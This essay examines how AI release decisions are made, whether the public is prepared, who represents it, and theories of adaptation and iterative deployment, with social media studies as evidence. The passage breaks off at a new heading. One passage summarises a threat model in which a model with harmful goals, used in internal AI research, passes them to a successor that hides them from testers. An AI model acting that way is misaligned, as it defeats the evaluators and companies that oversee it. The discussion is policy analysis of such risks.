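# Public preparedness for new AI systems and who represents the public in release decisions

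## What a release decision is and what it means for the public to be prepared

A release decision is the choice of whether, when, to whom and under what conditions to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system available. On 9 June 2026 the US developer Anthropic released a single model under two names, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, went on general release, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a few trusted organisations to help defend computer systems.

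Developers make most release decisions themselves, and they often justify the timing by what society is ready for. This raises the questions of whether the public is prepared for the systems that reach it and who represents the public in decisions to release them.

### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. The scale is finer than the common division of AI systems into released and unreleased, or open and closed. At the fully closed level, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen began at this level. In a gradual or staged release, the developer makes the system available in steps and uses the time between them to watch for misuse and study possible harms, as OpenAI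 did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. With hosted access, people use the model through a web page or an app while it runs on the developer's machines, as with ChatGPT. Access through a programming interface (API) lets other companies build the model into their software without receiving a copy. At the next level, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A fully open release adds the training data, the code and the documentation. The BigScience research community, with more than 1,000 members, developed its language model BLOOM in this way.

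Solaiman treats who gets access to a model as partly separate from what they get access to. A developer can limit a hosted model to chosen users. It can try to do the same with a downloadable model, but the limit is unreliable because people share the files. Five levels of release are enough for most purposes: internal use, selected partners, staged access, a general product and downloadable weights.

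These steps differ greatly in whether the developer can reverse them. The developer can simply stop internal use. It can also cut off access for partners or the general public, as long as the model runs only on machines that it or its cloud providers control. On 12 June, within three days of the June release, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to withhold both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a model it had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The government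 lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Even a recall like this one is incomplete. People kept whatever they had made or learned with the model in those three days, including knowledge of any software flaws it had helped them find.

A developer that releases a system in stages can cancel the next stage, but whether it can reverse earlier ones depends on the form in which it released the system. A leak can also disrupt the plan. In 2022, Stability AI intended to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model for a while before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A developer cannot recall public weights because copies are on machines it cannot reach, and the owners of those copies can weaken or remove the safeguards by training the model further.

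Withholding a capability from the public also works only for a limited time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) estimates that the best models with public weights are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, a developer that limits a capability to selected partners delays wider access by months, and the rest of society may or may not use that time to prepare.

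The most open release does not always reach the most people. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a system available, from access, which also depends on money, technical ease and whether the system is useful to a given person (for instance, whether it works in their language). Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 excluding the server. People need only a browser to use a closed model on a free chat page. A hosted product therefore often affects the general public more than published weights do, even though publishing weights is permanent.

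In November 2026, Anthropic again split a release into a general version and a restricted one. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offered Fable to all users and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a similar arrangement for models with strong hacking abilities, giving unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

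### The four parts of public preparedness

According to Axios, when Anthropic previewed the first of its Mythos-class models, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. That is a test of the product. Public preparedness, or readiness, is the extent to which the people and institutions affected by a release understand the technology, can use it, can defend against its harms and accept its arrival. People discussing whether society is ready tend to lump these four things together, but a society can easily have one without the others.

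One part of being prepared is understanding roughly what a system can do, where it goes wrong and what other people might do with it. A University of Wisconsin-Madison group that studies the public side of new science surveyed nearly 2,200 researchers who had published on AI in 2022. It reported in The Conversation that 90.3% of them expected AI applications to have unintended consequences and that 75.9% did not think society was prepared for the effects. Many informed people therefore expected problems, and most of them thought society lacked the other things it needed to be prepared. Their answers are opinions about society, not measurements of it, and date from the year ChatGPT appeared. They also show that a few thousand specialists may understand a lot about AI while most people understand little.

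People often become skilled at using an AI system without understanding it. Someone can have a chatbot produce a competent summary of a long contract in a minute and not know which sentence of the summary is false. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2026 edition of the international safety report cited early findings on "automation bias", the habit of trusting a system's results without enough scrutiny. Practice alone may not correct this habit, because users have little reason to check a tool that is usually right.

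Defences and institutions protect people whether or not they know about them. They include fraud checks at a bank, regulators, public testing bodies and software that detects AI-generated images. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 safety report called for more of these, in particular stronger critical infrastructure, better detection tools and institutions able to respond to new threats. The launch of Fable 5 is an example of defences without the other parts of preparedness. In the weeks before it, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. A person who opened Fable 5 on its first day benefited from that work even if they had never heard of these groups, knew nothing about AI and didn't want it around.

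The remaining part of preparedness is acceptance. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days of its launch in November 2022. United Nations University's *The Great AI Release* contrasts that speed with conditions at the time, when most users had little grasp of the system's limits, schools had made no plans, the law did not fit, and there was hardly any way to verify what was synthetic. The essay argues for slower release and offers no measurements of its own, but the contrast is fair. Uptake is only a rough sign of acceptance, because early users tend to be curious people and later users may include those whose employer or school left them no choice.

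Preparedness also depends on which system is released and to whom. A country may be ready for a chatbot that drafts letters but not for a model that finds flaws in its hospitals' software. If a system is released only to selected partners, only they need the skill to use it, although everyone else may still need defences against it. The release itself can also change how prepared people are. This is the main idea behind iterative deployment, the policy of releasing each successive system early so that developers and society learn from its use.

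### Three senses of representation

A developer who announces that society is ready for a new model is speaking on behalf of many people. The political theorist Michael Saward would call this a representative claim, in which someone claims to know what is in the interest of others and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. Whether the claim is a good one depends on what representing people involves, and the usual starting point for that question is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The following account draws on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*.

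Pitkin distinguished several views of representation, and three ideas from her work matter most for release decisions. Descriptive representation means that decision-makers resemble the people they decide for in background, experience or interests. Substantive representation is, in Pitkin's words, "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them", which a person can do without resembling them. Authorisation concerns how the decision-maker got the power to decide. Pitkin treated this separately from accountability, the ability of the represented to punish or remove the decision-maker. For release decisions it is simpler to combine the two, so authorisation here means that the people affected have given someone the right to decide and can take it back.

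A board can resemble the public without acting on its behalf or being chosen by it. In an imagined company, nine directors have to decide whether to release a model that can imitate any voice from a short recording. The founder picked them to match the national population in age, sex, income, region and schooling. All nine also hold shares that will rise if the model is released this quarter, and they vote to release it without finding out what anyone else thinks.

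If the nine people making the decision were all rich engineers from the same city, they could still serve a public they do not resemble. They could commission surveys, learn that people are afraid of calls from fake relatives, and hold the model back until banks have stopped accepting a voice as proof of identity. But nobody outside the company could stop them if they changed their minds the next year.

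Or suppose that a law gives every adult a vote for the board. The voters choose nine famous executives who said nothing about voice models during the campaign. The new board then releases this model against the wishes and interests of most of the people who elected them. The board members had the right to make that decision, and the voters can remove them at the next election, but by then the model will have been in use for years.

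A complaint about one sense of representation does not establish a failure in another. The charge that release decisions reflect elite opinion (the views of executives, researchers, investors and senior officials with unusual influence over a technology) is mainly about substantive representation. Supporting it requires comparing what these people want with what the public wants, not just showing that they are wealthier and more technical than everyone else.

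Pitkin thought that people should choose representatives for what they do, not what they look like. Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist, argues that resemblance is valuable in some circumstances, including when people's interests are still unformed and nobody has put them into words. Her argument carries some weight for new technology because, before a new kind of AI system comes out, few people have a settled view of it that a board could look up. A director who has lived as they live may notice a problem that no survey has covered.

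Substantive representation is harder when people's views and interests conflict. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who does what constituents say they want, from a trustee, who does what he or she judges best for them. A board that released a model over public objections, sincerely believing that people would later be glad of it, would be acting as a trustee. Pitkin combined the two roles by allowing representatives to use their own judgement, but not in persistent conflict with the people they act for. Political scientists have never agreed on how to measure interests and have mostly used expressed preferences instead. Evidence about who represents the public on AI has the same limit, because surveys record what people say they want.

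Authorisation does not guarantee trust. In a 2020 survey of Americans by the Wisconsin group, 8.5% mostly or very much trusted Congress, an elected body, to keep society's best interest in mind in the development of AI, and 9.5% said the same of Facebook.

### The public, stakeholders and users

A user is someone who operates the system. A stakeholder is a person or group with a particular interest in the decision, and the public is everyone, including people who will never touch the system and do not know that a decision is due. Solaiman and colleagues list developers, outside companies that build on a model, researchers, users and customers, and regulators among those whom a release affects, and they add the members of society whom its outputs reach. (They call all of these stakeholders. The narrower use of the word keeps the last group from disappearing among the others.)

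With the voice model, the users are the people who make recordings with it. Voice actors, banks and telephone companies are stakeholders. A pensioner who gets a call from someone faking her grandson's voice is a member of the public, and the developer's customer surveys would probably miss her. Users are also a skewed sample because most of them have already decided that they want the product. Even buyers and users are different people when a firm pays for a system that its staff have to use.

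Organisations often decide early which of these groups to consult, and may do so months before anyone debates a launch date. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the planning stage of risk management already determines which stakeholders an organisation engages with and how much risk it will accept.

### Who should decide

Solaiman found in 2023 that the organisations developing AI systems largely determined how they released them, and the events of June 2026 showed that a government can overrule such an organisation overnight. Neither fact settles who ought to have the say. Four answers recur:

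- Buyers should decide, by paying for the systems they want and refusing the ones they do not.
- Experts and developers should decide, because they know best what a system can do and how it might fail.
- Elected governments should decide, or at least be able to block an unsafe release through a process laid down in law.
- The public itself should decide through deliberation, for instance in mini-publics, groups chosen by lot to learn about an issue and give a judgement on it.

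## Theories of how societies adapt and when to release

Whoever decides whether to release an AI system also has to decide when. Releasing early gives people more time to adapt if they do so mainly by living with a technology, but it may be a serious mistake if the release can do irreversible damage. Two theories much older than modern AI, cultural lag and the Collingridge dilemma, bear on this choice, and OpenAI has developed its own argument for releasing early.

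### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn set out the idea of cultural lag in 1922. He separated material things, such as machines and factories, from the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to them. He thought that in modern societies the material things usually change first, which leaves people living under rules made for earlier conditions until laws and customs catch up.

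Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents in the United States. When people worked with simple tools, accidents were rare, and an injured worker could sue a careless employer. Machines made accidents common, but employers could escape liability if the worker had accepted the risks of the job or had also been careless, or if a fellow worker's mistake had caused the injury. Ogburn estimated that by 1870 about 3,500 men a year were dying in industrial accidents, based on a later death rate of about one per thousand and the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs in 1870. Yet no state had a workers' compensation law in force before 1910. By January 1922, 42 of the 48 states had one. Ogburn put the lag at about half a century, from 1850–70 to 1915.

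The end of this lag is easy to date because legislatures passed the laws in particular years. Dating the start requires a judgement about when the country ought to have acted, and calling society "behind" on AI requires the same kind of judgement. The length of a lag also depends on more than the technology. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, decades before the American states did.

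Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* points out that specialists mostly reject the idea that technology is an independent force to which people can only adapt, because societies also shape the technologies they get. Release decisions are a good example, since someone chooses the date and the conditions.

Ogburn's theory gives some support to both sides of the argument over when to release AI systems. If most rules change only after people have encountered the new machines, delaying a system's release also delays society's adjustment to it. Ogburn thought a society could adapt in advance, but only with a great deal of planning and foresight. He also expected lags to accumulate if material change kept accelerating, which is a reason to space releases out.

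### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Collingridge began with the premise that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and are able to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

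Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause. By the time everyone could see the pollution, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

The dilemma means that a developer can learn only a limited amount about a new AI system by delaying its release, because some effects appear only when many people use it. But if the developer releases it to everyone at once, schools and businesses may come to rely on it before the bad effects are clear. Slow lawmaking makes this worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

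Collingridge thought people could manage the dilemma by preferring decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo easily. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and managing how entrenched any one of them becomes. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

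Applied to AI, this favours hosted models over published weights, which a developer cannot recall. OpenAI told a US government agency, in a comment on open model weights, that it had disrupted groups using its models to help with cyberattacks, and that it could not have done so if the weights had been public. But correcting a mistake can take more than switching a model off. If hospitals had built their appointment systems on the model, switching it off would itself cause harm.

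Croy found a gap in Collingridge's remedy of making technologies easy to correct. Doing so costs money, and how much is worth spending depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Judging that requires some ability to predict, which Collingridge had said people lack at the start. Croy answers that most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. AI developers are in a similar position, since they can test a model for some dangers before release but cannot foresee everything that millions of people will do with it.

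It can make sense to restrict an AI system before its risks are well understood. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares early action on AI to closing borders in a pandemic. Closing borders does the most good at the beginning, when officials know least about the disease. If they wait until they know more, the disease will have spread and closing borders will help less.

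### The argument for iterative deployment

The two theories leave open how to balance learning from use against the risk of entrenchment. OpenAI's answer is iterative deployment, and it has defended this policy in a series of essays from 2023 to 2026. Many of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Put together, the essays contain roughly this argument:

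1. AI becomes more powerful through a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last.
2. Nobody can work out the effects of these systems from theory alone, so developers and the public have to learn from use.
3. If people and institutions have time with each system, they will come to understand it, adapt to it and regulate it.
4. Mistakes cost less with early systems, because early systems can do less.
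5. If a developer keeps building but stops releasing, the public will eventually face a sudden jump to a far more capable system.
6. Developers should therefore release each system early and use what they learn to make the next one safer.

Most of this was already in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023. It said that a gradual transition was better than a sudden one and would let people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". It also warned against situations where society has only one chance to get things right. The premise about a series of systems became prominent in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025. Altman (2026) added in *Our principles* that society has to contend with each new level of capability and that this takes time. The premise about a sudden jump is mostly implicit, and it follows from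 the preference for gradual change only if development continues while the public waits.

The 2025 essay also reinterpreted the staged release of GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI had at first held back for fear of misuse. The essay attributed this to an old belief that AGI would arrive in a single leap, which had led OpenAI to treat weak systems with "outsized caution". An earlier, harsher wording, quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, called the caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power.

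Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the GPT-2 discussions, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said that the belief in a sudden leap had played no part in the decision. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, so he considered the release an early case of iterative deployment. He also worried that OpenAI's new account would lead to a rule that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before holding anything back.

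A year later, Altman called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He and Brundage agree that the policy grew out of the GPT-2 release but disagree about whether the caution was justified. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that does not settle the disagreement, because OpenAI had to decide before it knew.

OpenAI has never presented early release as always right. In 2023 it said it would change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" as a possible harm. In 2025 it said it might limit some future models to trusted users. But none of these essays sets a test of adaptation that society must pass before the next system is released.

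### The adaptation cycle

The argument for iterative deployment depends on people using the time between releases to adapt, but it includes little detail on how they do so. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give a fuller account in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, given that it exists and has spread to a certain extent. Limits on what developers build or release are therefore a separate kind of measure.

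They argue that society will increasingly need to adapt because those limits will become less effective over time. One estimate put the computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 at $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more organisations can build a given capability, so any one organisation's caution matters less.

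Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to its harm into stages: developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Societies can adapt at each of the last three stages. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence makes that use less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

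Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends emails tailored to particular people in order to get into a company's computers. Suppose that a criminal uses a new language model to write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, gets in, steals weapon designs and sells them to a foreign government. The company and the authorities could respond by working through a cycle of three steps:

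1. **Identify and assess the risk.** Before release, the developer or an outside tester checks how well the model writes deceptive emails. After release, the developer watches for suspicious use, and companies report attacks.
2. **Find and compare responses.** For avoidance, the manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can make punishment more likely. For defence, it can train its staff, install software that flags suspect emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. For remedy, it can keep some false designs on its servers so that a thief cannot tell which ones are real. The people in charge then weigh the cost of each measure and how far it would get in the way of ordinary work.
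3. **Put the chosen responses in place and measure the results.** The manufacturer might send its own staff fake phishing emails before and after the training and count how many people click. If the number hardly falls, it goes back to the first step and looks again at the risk that remains.

Some of this adaptation can start before the public has the model. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded stronger defences in anticipation of AI that finds software flaws. Such early warning weakens the premise that society can learn about a model only once it is in general use.

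The cycle can also stall. Bernardi and colleagues point out that it took decades to bring in measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. People may not agree on the problem, institutions may lack money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. They recommend staged release to give society more time. They offer their examples as an aid to thinking and don't claim that any particular measure would work.

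### A backlog in numbers

Whether a society can keep up with new AI systems depends on both how often they arrive and how much work each one causes.

A banking regulator might have to revise its fraud rules for each new AI system. Suppose each revision takes six months, the regulator works on one at a time, and it can start only once the system is public. A developer releases a system in month 0 and another every four months after that. In the first two years, the developer releases six systems and the regulator finishes the rules for four, so the backlog grows by one system a year. The first system is on the market for six months before its rules are ready, and the sixth for 16 months.

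If a system comes out every *T* months and needs *R* months of work, a busy regulator's backlog changes by 1/*T* − 1/*R* systems a month, so it grows when *T* is smaller than *R*. With a release every eight months, a regulator with no backlog would always finish before the next release, but an existing backlog would clear slowly. Four years at the faster pace would leave four systems outstanding, and clearing them at the slower pace would take another eight years.

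Other changes to the assumptions also make a large difference:

| Assumption | Releases in two years | Work left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A system every 4 months, 6 months of work each | 6 | 12 months |
| A system every 8 months, 6 months of work each | 3 | None |
| A system every 4 months, but practice cuts the work from 6 months to 5, then 4, then 3 | 6 | None |
| A system every 4 months, but each set of rules also covers the following system | 6 | None |
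| The developer builds a system every 4 months but releases them three at a time, in months 8 and 20 | 2 | 20 months |

The growing backlog in the first row depends on the assumption that every system needs a separate response and that responding never gets easier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that the safeguards on AI systems may hold even when changes come faster than people can respond to them, because existing restrictions may already cover a change and a developer can postpone deployment.

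If exposure teaches people to respond faster, as OpenAI assumes, the regulator can cope with rapid releases. Otherwise, only slower progress or longer-lasting rules will help. In this example, holding systems back while still building them makes the backlog worse because the regulator loses eight months at the start, though it also keeps the first system from fraudsters during those months. If the developer privately showed the regulator each system as soon as it was ready, the remaining work would fall from 20 months to 12.

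Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He was not convinced that the changes between OpenAI's future systems would be that small.

### Objections to the premises

Scott Alexander, a blogger, accepted much of the case for gradual exposure but used it to criticize OpenAI. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), he argued that a company that believed in gradual exposure would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought nobody could claim that society had adapted to any of them.

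OpenAI later gave some evidence that exposure to AI teaches people less than one might hope. Three years after the launch of ChatGPT, its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense". This is a company's impression, and later evidence on how people have adapted to AI carries more weight. But the gap is easy to explain, because someone who uses a chatbot for recipes learns almost nothing about a system that can break into computers.

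The same essay contrasts two views of how AI will develop. If AI is a "normal technology", people will have a chance to adapt, and ordinary public policy should work. If superintelligence arrives at a speed humanity has not seen before, neither ordinary adaptation nor regulation may be enough. This is a significant concession, because the case for iterative deployment relies on people having time to adapt between systems.

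Releasing a steady series of systems does not guarantee society time to adapt, because continuous change can still be too fast for a legislature. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accuses OpenAI of treating "continuous" progress as if it meant slow progress. MIRI argues that nobody should build superintelligent AI under current conditions. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and it expects the transformation to begin within a few years.

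The premise that early mistakes do little harm was plausible for chatbots whose mistakes were things like bad poems. It becomes less plausible as systems become more capable, so it cannot justify early release indefinitely. Learning from a mistake is also of little use to people who cannot recover from it, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that some risks could cause irreversible damage if they go unchecked even for a while. MIRI argues in its response that researchers have no scientific duty to run an experiment that might kill everyone, and that the company should have to show its system is safe, rather than critics having to prove it is dangerous. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, described OpenAI's approach to Nolan as "reckless experimenting on the public".

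Alexander also argued that each advance by OpenAI moved the whole field forward and left less time to prepare. He observed that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney soon followed its image generator DALL-E. The timing fits his claim but does not prove it, since these companies might have built similar systems anyway. The best counterargument he could think of was that a careful developer should build a lead now and use it for safety work later, when the systems are dangerous enough to be worth studying. He doubted that any developer could keep such a lead, or would give up profits to use it that way.

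OpenAI also benefits commercially from the policy it recommends. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that learning from products in use suits the company's business. This interest is a reason to check the premises carefully, but it does not show that any of them is false.

### The case against delaying public release

A developer that delays releasing a model usually keeps using it internally, which is the starting point of *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay from the AI Futures Notes blog. By the time of writing, Anthropic had been using its first Mythos model internally for four months without releasing it to the public.

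The essay is mainly about the risk that an AI system, or a small group of people using one, takes control of society. AI companies use their newest models to help build the next ones. If a model with harmful goals does most of this work, it may pass those goals on to a more powerful successor. Testing the successor before public release may be too late, because it might be able to hide its goals from the testers and the company would be under strong commercial pressure to release it. Delaying public release therefore does little about the most dangerous stage, which takes place inside the company.

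While release is delayed, voters and most officials see only older models, so they underestimate what AI can do and respond too late. A few companies and senior officials have the strongest systems to themselves, and outside researchers cannot study those systems or use them in safety work. Giving selected partners access only partly solves these problems, according to the essay, because full public release does more to show what a model can do and to make people aware of it.

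Altman and Pachocki (2026), writing as AI developers, argue in *Built for broad benefit* that society is safer and more adaptable when many people have access to powerful AI. They compare AI with cars, which became broadly beneficial only once there were seatbelts, licences and crash tests. But they also want an international organisation that could slow the development of the most advanced AI, so that society's defences can keep pace.

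*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay can help against misuse. It considers delay good in the near term, unclear over one to five years, and probably bad in the long run, because each delay makes the eventual jump larger. It also concedes that public models help rivals do their own AI research, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing them.

Giving defenders the model first can have a considerable near-term benefit. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a release as a game between an attacker trying to exploit a software flaw and a defender trying to ship a fix. Both get the newest model in a public release, but in a pre-release only the defender does, and the attacker stays one generation behind. The paper finds that welfare depends on the gap in capability between the two sides rather than on how capable the models are overall. Its inputs are partly estimates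 from a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more useful than the exact numbers. It also considers only security, and leaves out what the public loses by knowing less.

Developers could keep the public informed in other ways, such as publishing test results for models they have not released. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that society's protection against catastrophic capabilities depends on the time between a developer telling governments about them and dangerous people obtaining them. A developer can lengthen that time by disclosing early, with or without a public release. The paper adds that, when it was written, governments had no mechanism to track the AI systems that companies use internally for research. Without one, delaying a release gives governments time to prepare only if the developer chooses to tell them what it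 has.

*Beware delaying public deployment* recommends that developers delay public release only if they also slow down development and their own internal use. For models that could nearly automate AI research, it recommends that companies reverse the usual order by releasing them to the public before using them to build their successors.

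## Experiments on social media: what adapting after the fact looked like

The argument for iterative deployment assumes that people learn to handle a technology by living with it. Social media is a test of this assumption. Companies released it to the public with few restrictions, and by 2021 more than half of the world's population had an account. Economists have since measured some of its effects on people who joined and on some who did not.

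### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook began with something close to a staged release. It launched at Harvard in February 2004, spread gradually to other American colleges and opened to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used the staggered timing to estimate Facebook's effects on students. They combined the dates on which it reached 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national survey of student health.

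Suppose Facebook reaches one college in spring 2004 and another a year later. If mental health worsens more at the first college than at the second during that year, the extra worsening is the estimated effect. Comparing changes rather than levels removes the effect of permanent differences between colleges, such as a heavier workload, and of anything that affects all students at once, such as a recession. The method fails if mental health at the early colleges would have worsened more anyway. As a check, the economists compared students at the same college, in the same wave of the survey, who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time.

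Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a change of this size moves a student from the middle to about the 53rd percentile.) That is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. An effect that is small for the average person can matter a great deal when nearly everybody joins. Braghieri and colleagues calculate, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades.

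Students also did worse the longer they had had Facebook, over a period of up to two and a half years. This counts against the idea that exposure alone teaches people to cope, at least in the first few years, though students may have found ways to protect themselves later.

The probable cause was unfavourable comparison with other people. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, and so had more reason to feel left out. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. Self-reports are imperfect evidence of mental health, but the students the researchers predicted to be most susceptible to mental illness also reported more diagnoses of depression and more antidepressant use.

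The study covers only college students and provides little evidence about social media today, because early Facebook had no news feed. It also leaves out benefits such as keeping in touch with distant friends, so it cannot show that Facebook made students worse off overall.

### Paying people to leave

Before the US midterm elections of 2018, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users about $100 each to stay off the site for four weeks. Their paper, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), found that the group's well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who kept their accounts. The group also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Many went on using Facebook less after the payments stopped.

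A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off for the first week only. The two groups therefore differed only in the length of the deactivation and the payment. At the start and the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

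Six weeks without Facebook improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041. The evidence for Instagram is weaker because the result is statistically significant on its own but not after adjusting for the many other outcomes the researchers tested. Leaving Facebook seemed to help people over 35 more, and leaving Instagram seemed to help women under 25 more, though the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

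These effects are small. Psychological treatments improve emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times as much as leaving Facebook did. On a different index, young Americans' emotional state worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. If the two indexes were comparable, leaving Facebook would make up for about a sixth of that decline.

Phone data showed that people spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps, which may partly explain the results. The experiment therefore compared one app with another more than life online with life offline.

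The experiment by Allcott and colleagues also measured what happens when one person leaves and nearly everyone else stays. They warn that the effects could differ if many users left at once. Someone who quits alone may sleep better but miss party invitations, and the two effects would partly cancel out. Braghieri and colleagues avoided this problem by studying what happened when Facebook reached a whole community.

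Employees of Meta, which owns both platforms, helped run the 2020 experiment. The independent academics worked unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

### Newer trials with young people

Some recent studies report much larger benefits. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* followed 373 young adults with an average age of 21 for two weeks, then offered them a week off social media. The 295 who accepted reported 24.8% less depression and 16.1% less anxiety afterwards. But the participants chose whether to take the break, as The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) pointed out, and the study had no randomly chosen comparison group. People who volunteer for a break may expect it to help, and some would have felt better that week anyway.

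In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned young adults either to use social media as usual or to limit their use for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day. The limits produced no meaningful improvement in well-being, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. But hardly anyone kept to them. Participants began at nearly three hours a day, and of the 346 people with a time limit who provided later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes in even one of the weeks. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a real reduction would do, and better evidence that asking individuals to cut down doesn't work well.

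In 2026 the British government tried restricting teenagers' social media use at home. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) presents interviews with 13- to 17-year-olds about a month of these restrictions. One group had a limit of 15 minutes a day for each app, another had a curfew from 9 pm to 7 am, and a third removed selected apps completely. ICT Business' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions* reports that the pilots covered 309 households and that teenagers in all three groups described better sleep and concentration and more time with their families. Interviews like these can help show how a rule works in a household, but they cannot show how large its effect is.

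Studies with random assignment find smaller effects than those without it. Together, they suggest that social media modestly harms the average user's mood, but it is quite uncertain how much greater the benefit of leaving would be if people left together instead of individually.

### The collective trap

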